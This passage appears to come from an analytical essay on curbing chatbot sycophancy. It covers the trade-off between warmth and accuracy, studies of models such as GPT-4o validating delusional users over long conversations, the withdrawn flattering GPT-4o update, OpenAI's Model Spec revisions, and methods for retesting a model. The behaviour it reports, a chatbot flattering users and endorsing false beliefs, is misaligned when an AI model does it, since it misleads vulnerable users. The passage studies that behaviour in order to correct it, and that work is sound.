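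Making a model agree with users too rarely would make it needlessly critical. Suppose users state 100 beliefs, 80 of them true. The old model corrects 12 of the 20 false beliefs, and the new one corrects 18. If the new model also disputes 10% of the true beliefs, it makes six more corrections but eight new mistakes. The developer therefore has to reward agreement with users who are right as well as disagreement with those who are wrong.

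Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies. They leave open whether either approach would preserve both qualities.

Two other remedies help users judge the answers they get. One is to match the wording of an answer to the model's confidence, which helped readers in the simulation by Steyvers and colleagues. This requires a good measure of confidence, and first-person hedges can put people off using a system. The other is to tell users quickly whether an answer was correct. This helped people resist a consistently wrong adviser in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, but a chatbot can do it only when something can check the answer, as when a user runs code.

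### How much warmth to keep

People who confide in chatbots often want support, and withdrawing it could make them leave before they hear any useful advice. Aquilina and colleagues cite clinical research that treats a good relationship with the patient as essential. Psychiatrists question delusions cautiously, because a blunt challenge can make a patient defensive and damage that relationship. They advise acknowledging the patient's distress without agreeing with the false belief.

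Some chatbots already do something similar. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) found that as conversations with a delusional user grew longer, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tended to respond less safely, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more strongly. The latter two often drew on their relationship with the user to support a correction, and took responsibility for earlier mistakes.

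Sympathy may also matter less than agreement. In the simulations by Aquilina and colleagues, a model's failures to intervene were linked to how far it had accepted the user's premises, not to how much it had validated the user's emotions. The judge's ratings of emotional validation matched human ratings only moderately, so this result needs further testing. But it fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that a colder style did not make endorsement less persuasive.

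The best argument against warmth is that training may not be able to separate it from agreement. In their Nature study, Ibrahim and colleagues tried to change only the style, but their models became less accurate, especially with sad users, who may have the greatest need for good advice. Some users also don't want so much validation. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026) collects user complaints, including one that a chatbot had validated every negative interpretation of a co-worker's behaviour.

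For now, the evidence favours training models to acknowledge feelings briefly but not to endorse what users say regardless of the facts. A developer who can't do this without losing accuracy should make the model somewhat less warm, at least for medical and other high-stakes questions.

### Developers' written rules

OpenAI has tried to strike this balance in its Model Spec, which in February 2025 made "warm, empathetic, and helpful" the default style for its models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode*, the company also wanted them to be a "firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise". The rule was not enough to prevent the flattering GPT-4o update, which OpenAI had to withdraw two months later.

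The October 2025 version set more specific limits. It allowed a model to tell a lonely user that it was sorry and ask what would help, but not to say "You are so special to me" (OpenAI, 2025). It also barred the model from withholding facts that would materially change the user's understanding, unless a user or developer explicitly waived this rule.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version of the Model Spec in October 2026. This version drops most of the detailed rules on style, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that style should now adapt to what people prefer. Models must still approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks for a particular perspective. They may not take a side just because they predict the user wants them to.

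OpenAI therefore lets a model infer what style a user wants, but not what conclusion. The distinction is sensible, but the Nature study shows that changing a model's style can also change its conclusions, so OpenAI has to test for this effect. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that the revision also removed or played down principles such as kindness and love of humanity, which he does not consider matters of style.

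Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasizes character and virtue more. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026.

None of these documents shows how a model behaves. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, and in March 2026 it released tests that measure how well they follow it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes these tests.

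### Retesting the model

The developer should test the old and new versions on the same prompts, leaving out any it used to make the change. The tests should include long conversations, because Luthra's corrections wore off after a few turns, and should be run in the finished product as well as through the API. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares the API with chat interfaces over 20-turn conversations.

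Comparing the versions question by question makes small changes in accuracy easier to detect. Suppose that out of 1,000 questions, the new version gets 60 wrong that the old one got right, and 30 right that the old one got wrong, so accuracy falls by 3 percentage points. If the two versions were equally accurate, those 90 questions would split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about once in 500 tests.

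Measuring over-reliance requires another randomised test on people, comparing the old version with the new one. The developer should decide in advance how large a loss of accuracy or satisfaction it will accept. Lower trust is not a failure in itself, because people may have trusted the old version too much.

| Measure | What to compare | Signs that the change failed |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of the move | How often it appears in right and wrong replies, with a sample marked by people | The rate is unchanged, or another move has replaced it, such as endorsement in place of praise |
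| Accuracy | Errors on plain questions, and on the same questions from users who are sad, hold a false belief or hold a true one | Errors increase in any group, or the model disputes true beliefs |
| Over-reliance | How often people adopt wrong answers, and how often they adopt right ones | People still adopt as many wrong answers, or they reject right answers just as much more often |
| Satisfaction | Ratings of usefulness and of feeling understood, and willingness to return, both at once and some weeks later | People who came for support stop using it, or ratings rise along with over-reliance |
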